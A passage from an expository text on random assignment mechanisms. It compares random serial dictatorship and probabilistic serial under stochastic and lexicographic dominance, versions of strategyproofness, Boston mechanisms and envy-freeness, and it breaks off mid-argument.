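If agent 2 liked a and b equally, only the chance of avoiding c would matter, and agent 3's RSD lottery would dominate agent 2's own because it avoids c with probability 5/6 rather than 2/3. If agent 2 instead liked b and c equally, only the chance of a would matter, and agent 2's own lottery would dominate by 1/2 to 0. When ties leave only two groups of objects, any two lotteries can be compared by the chance of getting an object from the better group. Two different lotteries can then dominate each other. For example,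 if b and c are tied, agent 2's PS and RSD lotteries are equally good because both give a 1/2 chance of a.

### Lexicographic dominance

We can settle incomparable pairs of lotteries by assuming more about the agent. Suppose an agent with a strict ranking prefers the lottery that gives a higher chance of their first choice. If those chances are equal, the agent compares the chances of their second choice, and so on until they find a difference. This is lexicographic dominance, which works like alphabetical order. *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule* (2015) gives hockey standings and the step-by-step screening of job candidates as examples.

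By this rule, agent 2's own RSD lottery is better than agent 3's, because it gives a 1/2 chance of a and agent 3's gives none. Agent 2's PS lottery is better than their RSD lottery, because both give the same chance of a and PS gives a higher chance of b. Lexicographic dominance completes the partial order given by stochastic dominance. It ranks every pair of different lotteries, because any two have a first difference. It also never contradicts stochastic dominance, because if p strictly dominates q, then p must be ahead at the first difference. Otherwise p's running total would be below q's at that point.

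In a later version of the paper, Cho (2013) relates the rule to agents whose utilities for their first, second and third choices are 1, α, α² and so on, where α is close to 0. Each object is then worth far more than any object below it. The two orders agree in the limit. Suppose that p and q first differ at position j, where p gives d more probability than q. This advantage is worth d·α^(j−1). Each later object is worth at most α^j, and q's total probability advantage on them is at most 1, so that advantage is worth at most α^j. Once α is smaller than d, p has the higher expected utility.

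The α that works depends on which pair of lotteries is being compared. A lexicographic agent 2 would risk getting c instead of b for any chance of a, however small. This violates the continuity axiom, so no single utility function represents their preferences over all lotteries. When there are only finitely many lotteries, however, one α can work for every pair. Every entry in the RSD and PS matrices of our example is a multiple of 1/12, so unequal entries differ by at least 1/12, and expected utility with any α below 1/12 ranks all of those lotteries lexicographically. *Partial Strategyproofness* (Mennle and Seuken, 2014) uses the same fact about smallest differences to connect lexicographic preferences with ordinary utility functions.

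With three objects, lexicographic dominance is the limit as t goes to 0, and its mirror image, upward lexicographic dominance, is the limit as t goes to 1. Under upward lexicographic dominance, the lottery with the lower chance of the last choice is better, and the comparison moves up the ranking only if there is a tie. It also completes stochastic dominance, but it reverses the result for agent 2, who now prefers agent 3's lottery because it gives c with probability 1/6 instead of 1/3.

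If both lexicographic rules favor the same lottery over three objects, that lottery is ahead or level on both running totals, so it dominates. With four objects, this is no longer true. Suppose that an agent ranks the objects a, b, c, d and compares these lotteries:

| Lottery | a | b | c | d | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| q | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

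Lottery p gives a higher chance of the best object and a lower chance of the worst than q does, so both rules rank p above q. But someone with utilities of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 gets an expected utility of 0.55 from p and 0.70 from q, because they care mostly about getting one of their top two objects. Checking only the two extremes can therefore miss utility functions in between that fit the same ranking of objects but give q the higher expected utility.

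A lexicographic rule gives an answer for every pair by choosing one extreme part of the set of consistent utility functions and ignoring the rest. This is reasonable if the agents really do care overwhelmingly about their first choice. A ranking gives no evidence of that, and for an agent 2 with t = 0.9 the downward rule gets the comparison with agent 3 wrong. (The pairwise comparison extension, which Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) study in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, completes the order in yet another way, by favoring whichever lottery is more likely to give the better object.)

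### All, given or some

Any statement that compares an agent's lotteries can hold in three senses. It may hold for all utility functions consistent with the agent's ranking, for a given utility function, or for some consistent utility function. Take three statements about agent 2:

| Statement about agent 2 | Difference in expected utility | Holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Their PS lottery is at least as good as their RSD lottery | t/12 | Every t |
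| Their RSD lottery is at least as good as agent 3's | 1/2 − 2t/3 | t up to 3/4 |
| Their RSD lottery is at least as good as their PS lottery | −t/12 | No t |

A statement that holds for every utility function consistent with an agent's ranking also holds for the agent's actual function, and a statement that holds for the actual function holds for at least one consistent function. Neither converse is true, as the second row shows.

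By the equivalence theorem, "p is at least as good as q for all consistent functions" means that p dominates q. Similarly, p is at least as good as q for some consistent function exactly when q does not strictly dominate p. If q strictly dominates p, then q is better for every consistent function. Otherwise, either the two lotteries are the same or p is ahead at some position, and a large enough utility gap there makes p better. So we can check the "all" and "some" versions from the ranking alone, but the "given" version requires the agent's utilities.

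An organizer who has only the rankings can treat the "all" version as a guarantee. The "some" version means only that the ranking doesn't prove the opposite, so the agent's actual preference may still go the other way. Aziz and colleagues call a fairness property "necessary" if it holds for all consistent utility functions and "possible" if it holds for some. Heo and colleagues make the same distinction for efficiency, using the terms "unambiguous" and "ambiguous".

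An organizer may know more about an agent's utilities than the ranking reveals. In *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions*, Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015) start from any set of utility functions that the organizer considers plausible. Stochastic dominance is the special case where that set contains every von Neumann–Morgenstern function consistent with the ranking. If the organizer knew that agent 2's t was below 1/2, every plausible function would favor agent 2's own RSD lottery over agent 3's. A smaller set makes the "all" version easier to satisfy and the "some" version harder.

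The "some" version needs more care when a property involves several comparisons, because a different utility function might justify each one. Suppose an agent ranks the objects a, b, c, with utilities 1, t and 0, and has a 1/3 chance of each. This lottery is at least as good as getting b for certain exactly when t is at most 1/2, and at least as good as a 60% chance of a and a 40% chance of c exactly when t is at least 0.8. Neither alternative dominates the agent's lottery, so each comparison holds for some utility function consistent with the ranking. But no t satisfies both conditions, so the agent would prefer at least one of the alternatives whatever their utilities are.

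## Strategyproofness and the utilities it covers

Strategyproofness also involves many comparisons. An agent with a given ranking of three objects can lie in five ways, and the other two agents can submit 36 pairs of rankings, which makes 180 comparisons. In each one, the lottery from telling the truth must be at least as good as the lottery from lying, but this may hold for all utility functions consistent with the agent's ranking, for a given one, or only for some.

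### Three versions of the definition

This gives three definitions of strategyproofness for ordinal mechanisms:

- A mechanism is strategyproof for all consistent utilities if no lie ever raises an agent's expected utility, whichever of the utility functions behind their ranking is really theirs.
- It is strategyproof for a given utility function if no lie ever raises the expected utility of an agent who has that function.
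- It is weakly strategyproof if no lie ever gives an agent a different lottery that stochastically dominates the truthful one.

In each case, "ever" covers every combination of reports from the other agents, truthful or not, so an agent doesn't have to guess what the others will report.

By the equivalence theorem, the "all" version holds exactly when the truthful lottery dominates the lottery from every lie, which is sd-strategyproofness. Basteck and Ehlers, like most of the literature, call this property simply strategyproofness. Hosseini and colleagues call it sd-strategyproofness, and define plain strategyproofness to mean that an agent can't gain by lying "given a utility model" that fits their ranking. Under that definition, the same ordinal mechanism can be strategyproof for one group of people and not for another group with the same rankings.

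The three versions of strategyproofness determine what an organizer can tell participants. If the mechanism is sd-strategyproof, the organizer can advise everyone to report their true ranking without asking how much they value each object. If it is strategyproof only for some utility functions, the organizer has to add a condition, such as "if your second choice is worth less than three-quarters of your first", and participants have to work out whether they meet it. If it is only weakly strategyproof, the organizer can warn participants that any lie that changes their lottery lowers their chance of getting one of their top k objects for some k, but the lie may still raise their expected utility.

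### Random serial dictatorship

RSD is sd-strategyproof. With the other agents' reports and the order of choosing fixed, the objects that remain at an agent's turn depend only on the earlier agents' choices, which the agent's own report cannot change. The mechanism gives the agent the remaining object that their report ranks highest. A true report therefore gets them their favorite remaining object, and a lie gets them either the same object or a worse one.

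This holds in all n! orders. So for every k, in any order where a lie gets the agent one of their top k objects, the truth does too. The truthful lottery therefore gives at least as high a chance of a top-k object for every k, so it dominates the lottery from lying.

The argument holds for any draw that doesn't depend on the reports, even if some orders are more likely than others. It also shows that an agent who knew the order in advance could not do better by lying.

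### A profitable lie under probabilistic serial

PS is not sd-strategyproof, as agent 3 in our example shows. Their true ranking is b, a, c, and if they report it, they get b with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. Suppose they report a, b, c instead, while agent 1 still reports a, c, b and agent 2 still reports a, b, c. The eating now goes as follows.

| Time | Agent 1 eats | Agent 2 eats | Agent 3 eats |
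|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | a | a | a |
| 1/3 to 5/6 | c | b | b |
| 5/6 to 1 | c | c | c |

With this lie, agent 3 gets 1/3 of a, 1/2 of b and 1/6 of c. The same lie under RSD gives the same lottery, so the two mechanisms differ here only in what agent 3 gets for telling the truth.

| Agent 3's chances of b, a, c | True report | Reports a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| RSD | 5/6, 0, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
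| PS | 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |

Under RSD, the lie only moves probability from b to a, which agent 3 likes less. Under PS, it also lowers agent 3's chance of getting c, their last choice. This happens because three agents now eat object a instead of two, so it runs out at time 1/3 instead of 1/2. Agent 1 then moves on to c, having eaten 1/6 less of a. This leaves 1/6 more of a and b together for agents 2 and 3, who each get 1/12 more of these two objects and 1/12 less of c.

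If agent 3 values a, their middle choice, at t, then telling the truth under PS gives them an expected utility of 3/4 and lying gives them 1/2 + t/3. Lying is better exactly when t is greater than 3/4. By lying, agent 3 gives up some chance of b for a better chance of avoiding c, which helps only if they like a nearly as much as b. Mennle and Seuken open their paper with the same example under different labels, and they state their advice to participants as a limit on t.

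### Why no lie under PS dominates the truth

Agent 3's lie lowers their chance of getting their first choice, so it doesn't stochastically dominate telling the truth. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that no profitable lie under PS dominates telling the truth when each agent receives one object, which makes the mechanism weakly strategyproof.

Suppose that an agent's favorite object is a. If they are truthful, they eat a from time 0 until it runs out at some time T, so their chance of getting it is T. If they lie, they spend some time eating other objects first. There are two cases:

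1. If a runs out at time T or earlier, the agent has had at most T units of time to eat it.
2. If a lasts beyond T, the other agents have still eaten as much of it by time T as they would have otherwise. The lie can only make the other objects run out sooner, so anyone who would have been eating a at a given moment is eating it now as well. The others have therefore eaten at least 1 − T of it, which leaves at most T for the liar.

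So no lie raises the chance of the first choice. A lie can keep that chance at T only if the agent eats a until it runs out, just as a truthful agent does. If the agent delays and anyone else wants a, the others keep eating it after time T and the agent gets less of it. If nobody else wants a, T is 1, and the agent needs the whole period to eat all of it.

Once a is gone, the same argument applies to the best remaining object, and so on down the ranking. So if a lie changes an agent's lottery, it lowers their chance of the highest-ranked object whose chance changes. At that position, the running total is lower under the lie than under the truth, so the lottery from lying can't dominate the truthful one.

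### When agents receive several objects

The argument relied on each agent having exactly enough time to eat one whole object. With more objects than agents, the eating lasts longer, and an agent can sometimes put off eating a favorite that no one else wants. Suppose two agents share four objects and receive two each. Agent 1 ranks them a, b, c, d and agent 2 ranks them b, c, d, a. PS now runs from time 0 to time 2. If agent 1 reports truthfully, agent 1 eats a while agent 2 eats b, and then the two share c and d. If agent 1 reports the order b, a, c, d instead, the two share b first, and agent 1 still has time to eat all of a.

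| Agent 1's report | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (true) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b, a, c, d | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The lie gives agent 1 a half chance of b in place of a half chance of c, with no other loss, so anyone with agent 1's ranking would gain from it. Kojima (2009) showed in *Random assignment of multiple indivisible objects* that PS in this setting is not even weakly strategyproof.

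RSD can fail in the same way if the agents take turns picking one object at a time. In the example, if agent 1 goes first and picks truthfully, they take a, agent 2 takes b, and agent 1 ends up with a and c. If agent 1 takes b first, agent 2 takes c, and agent 1 ends up with a and b. When agent 2 goes first, the lie makes no difference. The proof for RSD fails because the objects left on an agent's second turn depend on the agent's first pick. One remedy is to give each agent a single turn. For m objects and n agents, Hosseini and colleagues let the first agent take m − n + 1 objects at once and each of the others take one.

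### One utility function against every lie

Weak strategyproofness is a condition on each lie separately, so it can hold even when no single utility function makes the truth at least as good as every lie. Balbuzanov, in *Convex Strategyproofness with an Application to the Probabilistic Serial Mechanism*, gives a numerical example. An agent who ranks three objects can tell the truth or choose between two lies:

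| Report | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Expected utility | Truth at least as good when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 + 0.30t | |
| Lie 1 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 + 0.70t | t ≤ 0.025 |
| Lie 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.41 | t ≥ 0.37 (rounded) |

Neither lie dominates the truth, but no value of t satisfies both conditions, so everyone with this ranking would gain from one lie or the other. An agent who doesn't know their own t could toss a coin to choose between the lies, which gives a lottery of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 that dominates the truth.

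Balbuzanov calls a mechanism convexly strategyproof if some consistent utility function makes the truth at least as good as all the lies together. The definitions differ in the order of "every" and "some":

| Property | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Strategyproofness | For every utility function, every set of reports from the others and every lie, the truth is at least as good |
| Convex strategyproofness | For every set of reports from the others, there is some utility function for which the truth is at least as good as every lie |
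| Weak strategyproofness | For every set of reports from the others and every lie, there is some utility function for which the truth is at least as good |

(When Mennle and Seuken restate the convex version, they require the same utility function to work whatever the others report. This is a stronger condition than Balbuzanov's.)

Balbuzanov's main result is that such a utility function exists exactly when no random mixture of reports, such as a coin toss between two of them, strictly dominates the truth. One direction is easy to prove. If the truth is at least as good as each lie for some utility function, it is also at least as good as any average of them, so no mixture can be strictly better than the truth, as a strictly dominating one would be.

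The proof of the other direction is geometric. In Heo and colleagues' triangle diagram of lotteries over three objects, the lotteries that dominate the truthful one form a wedge with its tip at the truthful lottery. The lotteries that the agent can reach by choosing a report or randomizing among reports form a polygon. If no mixture strictly dominates the truthful lottery, the wedge and the polygon touch only at the tip, so a straight line through the tip can separate them. That line is an indifference line, and its slope gives a value of t for which no misreport raises the agent's expected utility. With more objects, the wedge becomes a cone and the line a hyperplane. Balbuzanov needs a strict form of the separation theorem there, because the utilities must fall strictly from each object to the next.

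PS passes this stricter test. Suppose that some mixture of lies dominated the truth. It would have to give at least as high a chance of the first choice as the truth does. No lie under PS raises that chance, so every lie in the mixture must leave it unchanged. The same then follows for the second choice, the third, and so on. Every lie in the mixture therefore gives the same lottery as the truth, so the mixture can't strictly dominate it.

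### How different the utilities must be

Convex strategyproofness guarantees that some kind of agent can't gain by lying, but it doesn't specify which kind. Mennle and Seuken's partial strategyproofness specifies it with a bound r between 0 and 1 on the agent's utilities. With the utility of the agent's last choice set to 0, the utilities satisfy the bound if each object is worth at most r times as much as any object the agent ranks higher. (Mennle and Seuken call this uniformly relatively bounded indifference.) A small r allows only agents who see large differences between objects, while r = 1 allows everyone. A mechanism is r-partially strategyproof if no agent whose utilities satisfy the bound can gain by lying. The largest r for which this is true is the mechanism's degree of strategyproofness.

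With three objects, the bound means that t is at most r. Agent 3's lie shows that the degree of PS can't be more than 3/4 with three agents, and Mennle and Seuken calculated over all rankings that it is exactly 3/4. An organizer can therefore tell three participants that reporting truthfully is best for them if t is at most 3/4. Above that value, a participant could gain by lying if the others reported certain rankings.

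With four agents and four objects, the degree falls to 1/2. Suppose that the agents have these rankings:

| Agent | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | b, c, d, a |
| 3 | c, a, b, d |
| 4 | c, b, d, a |

If agent 1 is truthful, they get a with probability 3/4 and d, their last choice, with probability 1/4. If they put b first, they get a or b with probability 1/2 each. If d is worth 0, putting b first gives them higher expected utility when b is worth more than half as much as a.

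Some utility functions that break the bound are still safe. With five agents and five objects, the degree is again 1/2, but a computer search found that an agent with utilities 7.99, 4, 2, 1 and 0 can never gain by lying, even though 4 is slightly more than half of 7.99. However, for any utility function that breaks the bound, Mennle and Seuken construct an r-partially strategyproof mechanism that an agent with that function can manipulate, so no larger set of utility functions is safe for every mechanism with a given degree.

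A modified form of stochastic dominance is equivalent to checking all of the infinitely many utility functions that satisfy the bound. It multiplies the chance of the second choice by r, the chance of the third by r², and so on, before adding up the running totals. The mechanism is r-partially strategyproof exactly when each truthful total is always at least as high as the corresponding total from any lie. For agent 3 under PS, the second total is 3/4 for the truth and 1/2 + r/3 for the lie, so the condition is again r ≤ 3/4.

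An organizer can also raise the limit by mixing mechanisms. *Hybrid Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2013) studies rules that run PS with probability β and RSD otherwise. In our example, agent 3's truthful chance of b is then 5/6 − β/12, while the lie is still worth 1/2 + t/3. Agent 3 gains from lying only when t is greater than 1 − β/4, so equal weights on the two mechanisms raise the limit from 0.75 to 0.875. More generally, Mennle and Seuken prove that the organizer can meet any target degree below 1 while giving PS some positive weight.

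### What a swap may change

Mennle and Seuken also break strategyproofness down into three simpler axioms. Each concerns an agent who swaps two adjacent objects in their reported ranking, putting y above x when they prefer x.

- Swap monotonicity: either the agent's lottery doesn't change at all, or their chance of y rises.
- Upper invariance: their chances of the objects they rank above x don't change.
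- Lower invariance: their chances of the objects they rank below y don't change.

Agent 3's lie is a swap of this kind, with b as x and a as y. Their chances change as follows.

| Mechanism | Change in b | Change in a | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSD | −1/3 | +1/3 | 0 |
| PS | −1/4 | +1/3 | −1/12 |

Both mechanisms always satisfy swap monotonicity and upper invariance. PS violates lower invariance, because agent 3's chance of getting c falls when the agent swaps the two objects ranked above c.

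The first decomposition theorem states that a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when it satisfies all three axioms. A strategyproof mechanism must satisfy upper invariance. Suppose instead that the swap changes the agent's chance of some object above x, and take the highest such object. The original and swapped rankings are identical down to that object. If the swap raises the chance of getting it, an agent with the original ranking could gain by reporting the swapped one, and if the swap lowers that chance, an agent with the swapped ranking could gain by the opposite lie. The same reasoning from the bottom of the ranking gives lower invariance. The swap can then only move probability between x and y. If it moved any to x, the lottery from lying would dominate the lottery from telling the truth, so it must move probability to y or leave the lottery unchanged.

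Conversely, if all three axioms hold, swapping two neighboring objects in the reported ranking can only move probability from the better object to the worse one, so telling the truth dominates. Gabriel Carroll proved in 2012 that if no agent can ever gain from such a swap, no agent can gain from any other lie either.

Partial strategyproofness weakens in the step from single swaps to all lies. Mennle and Seuken (2015), in *Local Sufficiency for Partial Strategyproofness*, prove that if agents whose utilities satisfy the bound r cannot gain from a single swap, then agents whose utilities satisfy the bound r² cannot gain from any lie. With r = 0.8, for example, the guarantee against all lies covers only the bound 0.64. They also show that no exponent smaller than 2 would work for every mechanism.

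A mechanism that violates swap monotonicity or upper invariance can make a lie better than the truth for everyone with the same ranking. Mennle and Seuken give an example of each violation. In the first, a mechanism gives agents their reported first choice with probability 1/3 and their reported second choice with probability 2/3. This violates swap monotonicity, and every agent does better by listing their second choice first. In the second, an agent ranks four objects a, b, c, d. The truth gives them an even chance of b or d, while swapping b and c in their report gives them an even chance of a or c. Their chance of c rises, as swap monotonicity requires, but their chance of a also rises, which violates upper invariance. The agent prefers the lie under any utilities consistent with their ranking.

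Partial strategyproofness does not require lower invariance. By the second decomposition theorem, a mechanism is r-partially strategyproof for some r above 0 exactly when it satisfies swap monotonicity and upper invariance. Together, these axioms are equivalent to the property we found for PS: any lie that changes the agent's lottery lowers their chance of the highest-ranked object whose chance changes. With a fixed number of agents and objects, only finitely many reports are possible, so there is a smallest nonzero amount, δ, by which a lie can change any chance. A lie that changes the lottery therefore lowers the agent's chance of some object by at least δ, and at best gives them the next-ranked object for certain. If the next object is worth no more than δ times as much, the lie can't benefit the agent, so the mechanism is δ-partially strategyproof.

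This guarantee may be far from the best possible. In our example, the lie changes the chance of c by 1/12, so the proof can't guarantee a degree above 1/12 for PS, whereas the actual degree is 3/4.

The argument also links partial strategyproofness to lexicographic preferences, under which an agent never gives up any chance of a preferred object for a better chance of less preferred ones. For a fixed number of agents and objects, a mechanism is therefore partially strategyproof for some positive r exactly when lexicographic agents cannot gain by lying. Partial strategyproofness weakens to this condition as r approaches 0 and becomes full strategyproofness as r approaches 1.

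If upward lexicographic agents, who care first about avoiding their last choice, can never gain by lying either, the mechanism must also satisfy lower invariance. By the first decomposition theorem, it is then fully strategyproof. Checking these two extreme types of agent is therefore enough for a whole mechanism, although it isn't enough for comparing a single pair of lotteries over four objects. PS fails for upward lexicographic agents, since agent 3 lowers their own chance of getting c by lying.

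A mechanism can be convexly strategyproof but not partially strategyproof. Mennle and Seuken give an example with one agent and three objects. Reporting b above c gives the agent an even chance of b or c, and reporting c above b gives them a 1/4 chance of a and a 3/4 chance of c. If they rank the objects a, b, c and value them at 1, t and 0, telling the truth gives an expected utility of t/2 and lying gives 1/4, so they gain by lying when t is below 1/2. The agents who gain by lying are those with the largest gap between their first and second choices, and lowering r doesn't exclude them.

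### Two Boston mechanisms

School districts often use a procedure that economists call the Boston mechanism. In round one, each student applies to their first choice, and each school accepts applicants in order of priority until it is full. In round two, the rejected students apply to their second choice, and so on. Harvard's housing procedure of 1977 worked in much the same way. Under the adaptive Boston mechanism, which is more common in Europe, rejected students skip full schools and apply to their favorite school that still has places.

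The adaptive version looks harder to manipulate because students don't waste a round on a school that is already full. Mennle and Seuken note that earlier ways of comparing mechanisms couldn't establish this, but partial strategyproofness does. Suppose four students compete for one place at each of four schools, with a single random priority order. Student 1's true ranking is a, c, b, d. Students 2 and 3 rank a first and b second, and student 4 ranks c first.

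| Mechanism and student 1's report | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, true report | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Boston, reports a, b, c, d | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Adaptive Boston, either report | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Under the ordinary Boston mechanism, if student 1 reports truthfully and doesn't get a, student 1 applies in round two to c, which student 4 has already taken, while another student takes b. Ranking b above c instead gives student 1 a 1/3 chance of b in place of d, so the lie dominates the truth. The ordinary mechanism isn't even weakly strategyproof in this case, and its degree of strategyproofness is 0. Mennle and Seuken prove that the adaptive version always has a positive degree, as long as every priority order could be the one that all schools share. With a uniform lottery, they calculated a degree of 1/2 with three schools and 1/3 with four, for the small numbers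 of students they could check. These are lower than the 3/4 and 1/2 they found for PS with three and four agents.

The ordinary and adaptive Boston mechanisms also differ when mixed with RSD. Adding even a small share of the ordinary version can reduce the degree of strategyproofness to 0, while a mixture with the adaptive version can achieve any target degree below 1.

### How much a lie can gain

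Agents outside the bound may gain by lying, but *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (2020) proves that with equal numbers of agents and objects, a lie under PS never raises an agent's expected utility to more than 1.5 times the truthful level. Even with t close to 1, Agent 3's lie raises their expected utility only from 3/4 to about 5/6, a ratio of 1.11.

*Bounding the Incentive Ratio of the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Li, Sun and Xing, 2024) extends the result to any numbers of agents and objects. The limit for n agents is 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1.5 for two agents and approaches 2 as n grows. No lower limit would hold in all cases. In the earlier example with two agents and four objects, the ratio can be arbitrarily close to 1.5. If agent 1 values a and b at almost 1 and c and d at almost 0, it gets an expected utility of about 1 from telling the truth and about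 1.5 from lying.

These are worst cases over all non-negative utility functions, and like other ratios of expected utilities, they depend on where zero is on the scale.

### Larger markets

Many real assignment problems involve a few types of object with many copies of each, such as places at the same school. Kojima and Manea (2010), in *Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism*, show that for a fixed set of object types, an agent with a given utility function can't gain by lying under PS if there are enough copies of each type. This holds however many other agents there are and whatever they report.

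We can see this by enlarging our example. Suppose that there are q copies of each object and q agents with each of the three rankings. If everyone is truthful, the eating times are the same as before, so an agent who ranks the objects b, a, c still gets b with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. If one such agent reports a, b, c, then 2q + 1 agents eat a, which runs out at time q/(2q + 1), just before 1/2. Working through the remaining phases, the liar gets

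- a with probability q/(2q + 1),
- b with probability (q + 2)/(4q + 2), and
- c with probability q/(4q + 2).

With q = 1, these are the familiar 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Comparing the lie's expected utility with 3/4 shows that it pays only when

t > 1 − 1/(4q).

| Copies of each object (q) | The lie pays when t is above | Largest possible gain, on the scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
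| 10 | 0.975 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.9975 | 0.001 |

With enough copies, this lie becomes unprofitable for any given t below 1, but no finite number of copies makes it unprofitable for all such t at once, because it is still profitable when t is close enough to 1. PS therefore doesn't become fully strategyproof at any finite size, and an organizer who knows only the rankings can't rule out a profitable lie. Mennle and Seuken calculated that the degree of strategyproofness of PS rises as markets grow, and their student Daniel Abächerli proved in 2017 that it converges to 1.

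Azevedo and Budish define a related property, strategyproofness in the large, in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*. In the simplified form that Mennle and Seuken use, it requires that for any finite set of utility functions, the possible gain from lying shrinks toward zero as the market grows. PS has this property too, but so do some mechanisms that always reward lying. For example, suppose that with n agents, a mechanism gives an agent a fixed object with probability (n − 1)/n and the object they ranked last with probability 1/n. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks toward zero as n grows, but everyone still does best by listing their favorite object last, however large the market is.

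## Envy-freeness and the utilities it covers

Envy-freeness is a property of a single matrix because it compares the lotteries that different agents get from the same reports, whereas strategyproofness compares the lotteries that one agent would get from different reports. With three agents there are six comparisons, because each agent could envy either of the other two.

### Each agent judges by their own utilities

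A matrix is envy-free for given utility functions if, for every pair of agents i and j,

(expected utility of i's lottery, by i's utilities) ≥ (expected utility of j's lottery, by i's utilities).

Agent j's utilities don't appear, so we never have to decide whether agent 3 enjoys object b more than agent 2 would. Multiplying agent 3's utilities by a positive constant changes none of the comparisons, although, as we saw earlier, it can change whether RSD or PS has the higher total expected utility. Envy-freeness needs only a separate utility scale for each agent, which expected utility theory provides.

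### The ordinal versions

An organizer who has only rankings can use three other definitions:

- A matrix is sd-envy-free if each agent's lottery stochastically dominates every other agent's, by the first agent's ranking.
- It is possibly envy-free if each agent has some consistent utility function for which no other agent's lottery is better than their own.
- It is weakly sd-envy-free if no other agent's lottery strictly dominates an agent's own, by that agent's ranking.

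By the equivalence theorem, sd-envy-freeness is the same as envy-freeness for all consistent utility functions. Aziz and colleagues call this necessary envy-freeness. The versions of envy-freeness, like those of strategyproofness, differ in what "every" and "some" apply to.

| Property | What has to be true for each agent |
|---|---|
| sd-envy-freeness | For every consistent utility function and every other agent, the agent's own lottery is at least as good |
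| Envy-freeness for given utilities | By the agent's actual utility function, their own lottery is at least as good as every other agent's |
| Possible envy-freeness | There is some consistent utility function for which their own lottery is at least as good as every other agent's |
| Weak sd-envy-freeness | For every other agent, there is some consistent utility function for which their own lottery is at least as good |

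Each property implies the ones below it. The names vary between papers, and many economists, including Bogomolnaia and Moulin, call the sd version just "envy-free".

### Probabilistic serial

The next table shows all six comparisons in our example. Each cell gives the chance of getting the first-named agent's first choice, then the chance of getting that agent's first or second choice.

| Comparison | PS: own | PS: other's | RSD: own | RSD: other's |
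|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 with agent 2 | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 5/6 |
| Agent 1 with agent 3 | 1/2, 1 | 0, 1/4 | 1/2, 1 | 0, 1/6 |
| Agent 2 with agent 1 | 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Agent 2 with agent 3 | 1/2, 3/4 | 0, 3/4 | 1/2, 2/3 | 0, 5/6 |
| Agent 3 with agent 1 | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1/2 | 5/6, 5/6 | 0, 1/2 |
| Agent 3 with agent 2 | 3/4, 3/4 | 1/4, 3/4 | 5/6, 5/6 | 1/6, 2/3 |

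Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that under PS, for any rankings, an agent's own totals are never lower than another agent's. For any agent and any k, let T be the time when the last of that agent's top k objects runs out. Until then the agent eats nothing else, so they get exactly T of those objects in total. Everyone eats at the same speed, so nobody else can have eaten more than T of them by then, and none are left after that. The agent's chance of getting one of these objects is therefore at least as high as anyone else's. Since this holds for every k, the agent's lottery dominates all the others.

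Agent 2's top two objects are a and b, which are both gone at time 3/4. Agents 2 and 3 spent all of that time eating them, so their totals are equal. Agent 1 ate a for only half a unit of time before moving to c.

The proof depends on agents eating at equal speeds. PS belongs to a larger family of eating mechanisms in which speeds can differ between agents and over time. If two agents start on object a and one eats twice as fast, the faster agent gets 2/3 of it and the slower one gets 1/3. The slower agent's lottery then can't dominate the faster agent's.

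Katta and Sethuraman (2004), in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain*, extended PS to rankings with ties and kept it sd-envy-free. They compute flows through a network to decide which of several equally good objects an agent should eat. In one of their examples, agent 1 likes a and b equally and c least, agent 2 ranks the objects a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks them a, c, b. Agent 1 gets a 3/4 chance of b and a 1/4 chance of c. Agents 2 and 3 each have a 1/2 chance of a, but agent 1 doesn't envy them because it cares only about the chance of getting a or b, which is 3/4 for agents 1 and 2 and 1/2 for agent 3.

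### Random serial dictatorship

Under RSD, five of the six comparisons hold for every consistent utility function. In the sixth, agent 2 envies agent 3 when t is above 3/4, so RSD is not sd-envy-free.

We can see where the envy comes from by pairing each order of choosing with the one in which agents 2 and 3 trade places.

| Agent 1's place | If agent 2 precedes agent 3 | If agent 3 precedes agent 2 |
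|---|---|---|
| First | Agent 2 gets b, agent 3 gets c | Agent 2 gets c, agent 3 gets b |
| Middle | Agent 2 gets a, agent 3 gets b | Agent 2 gets c, agent 3 gets b |
| Last | Agent 2 gets a, agent 3 gets b | Agent 2 gets a, agent 3 gets b |

When agent 1 chooses first, agents 2 and 3 have the same chances. When agent 1 chooses last, agent 2 always gets a and agent 3 always gets b, and agent 2 prefers a. Agent 2 can therefore envy agent 3 only because of the middle row, where agent 1 chooses second. If agent 3 chooses last, agent 2 has taken a and agent 1 has taken c, so agent 3 gets b. If agent 2 chooses last, agent 3 has taken b and agent 1 has taken a, so agent 2 gets c. Across these two orders, agent 2 has an even chance of a or c, while agent 3 is sure of b.

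Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026) prove in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* that no agent values another's lottery at more than √2 times the value of their own.

### Why copying another report doesn't rule out envy

Many people expect RSD to be envy-free. Connor and colleagues report that other researchers quickly reached this conclusion in conversation, that ChatGPT gave it in early 2025, and that Wikipedia's article on the mechanism stated it until recently. The argument goes as follows:

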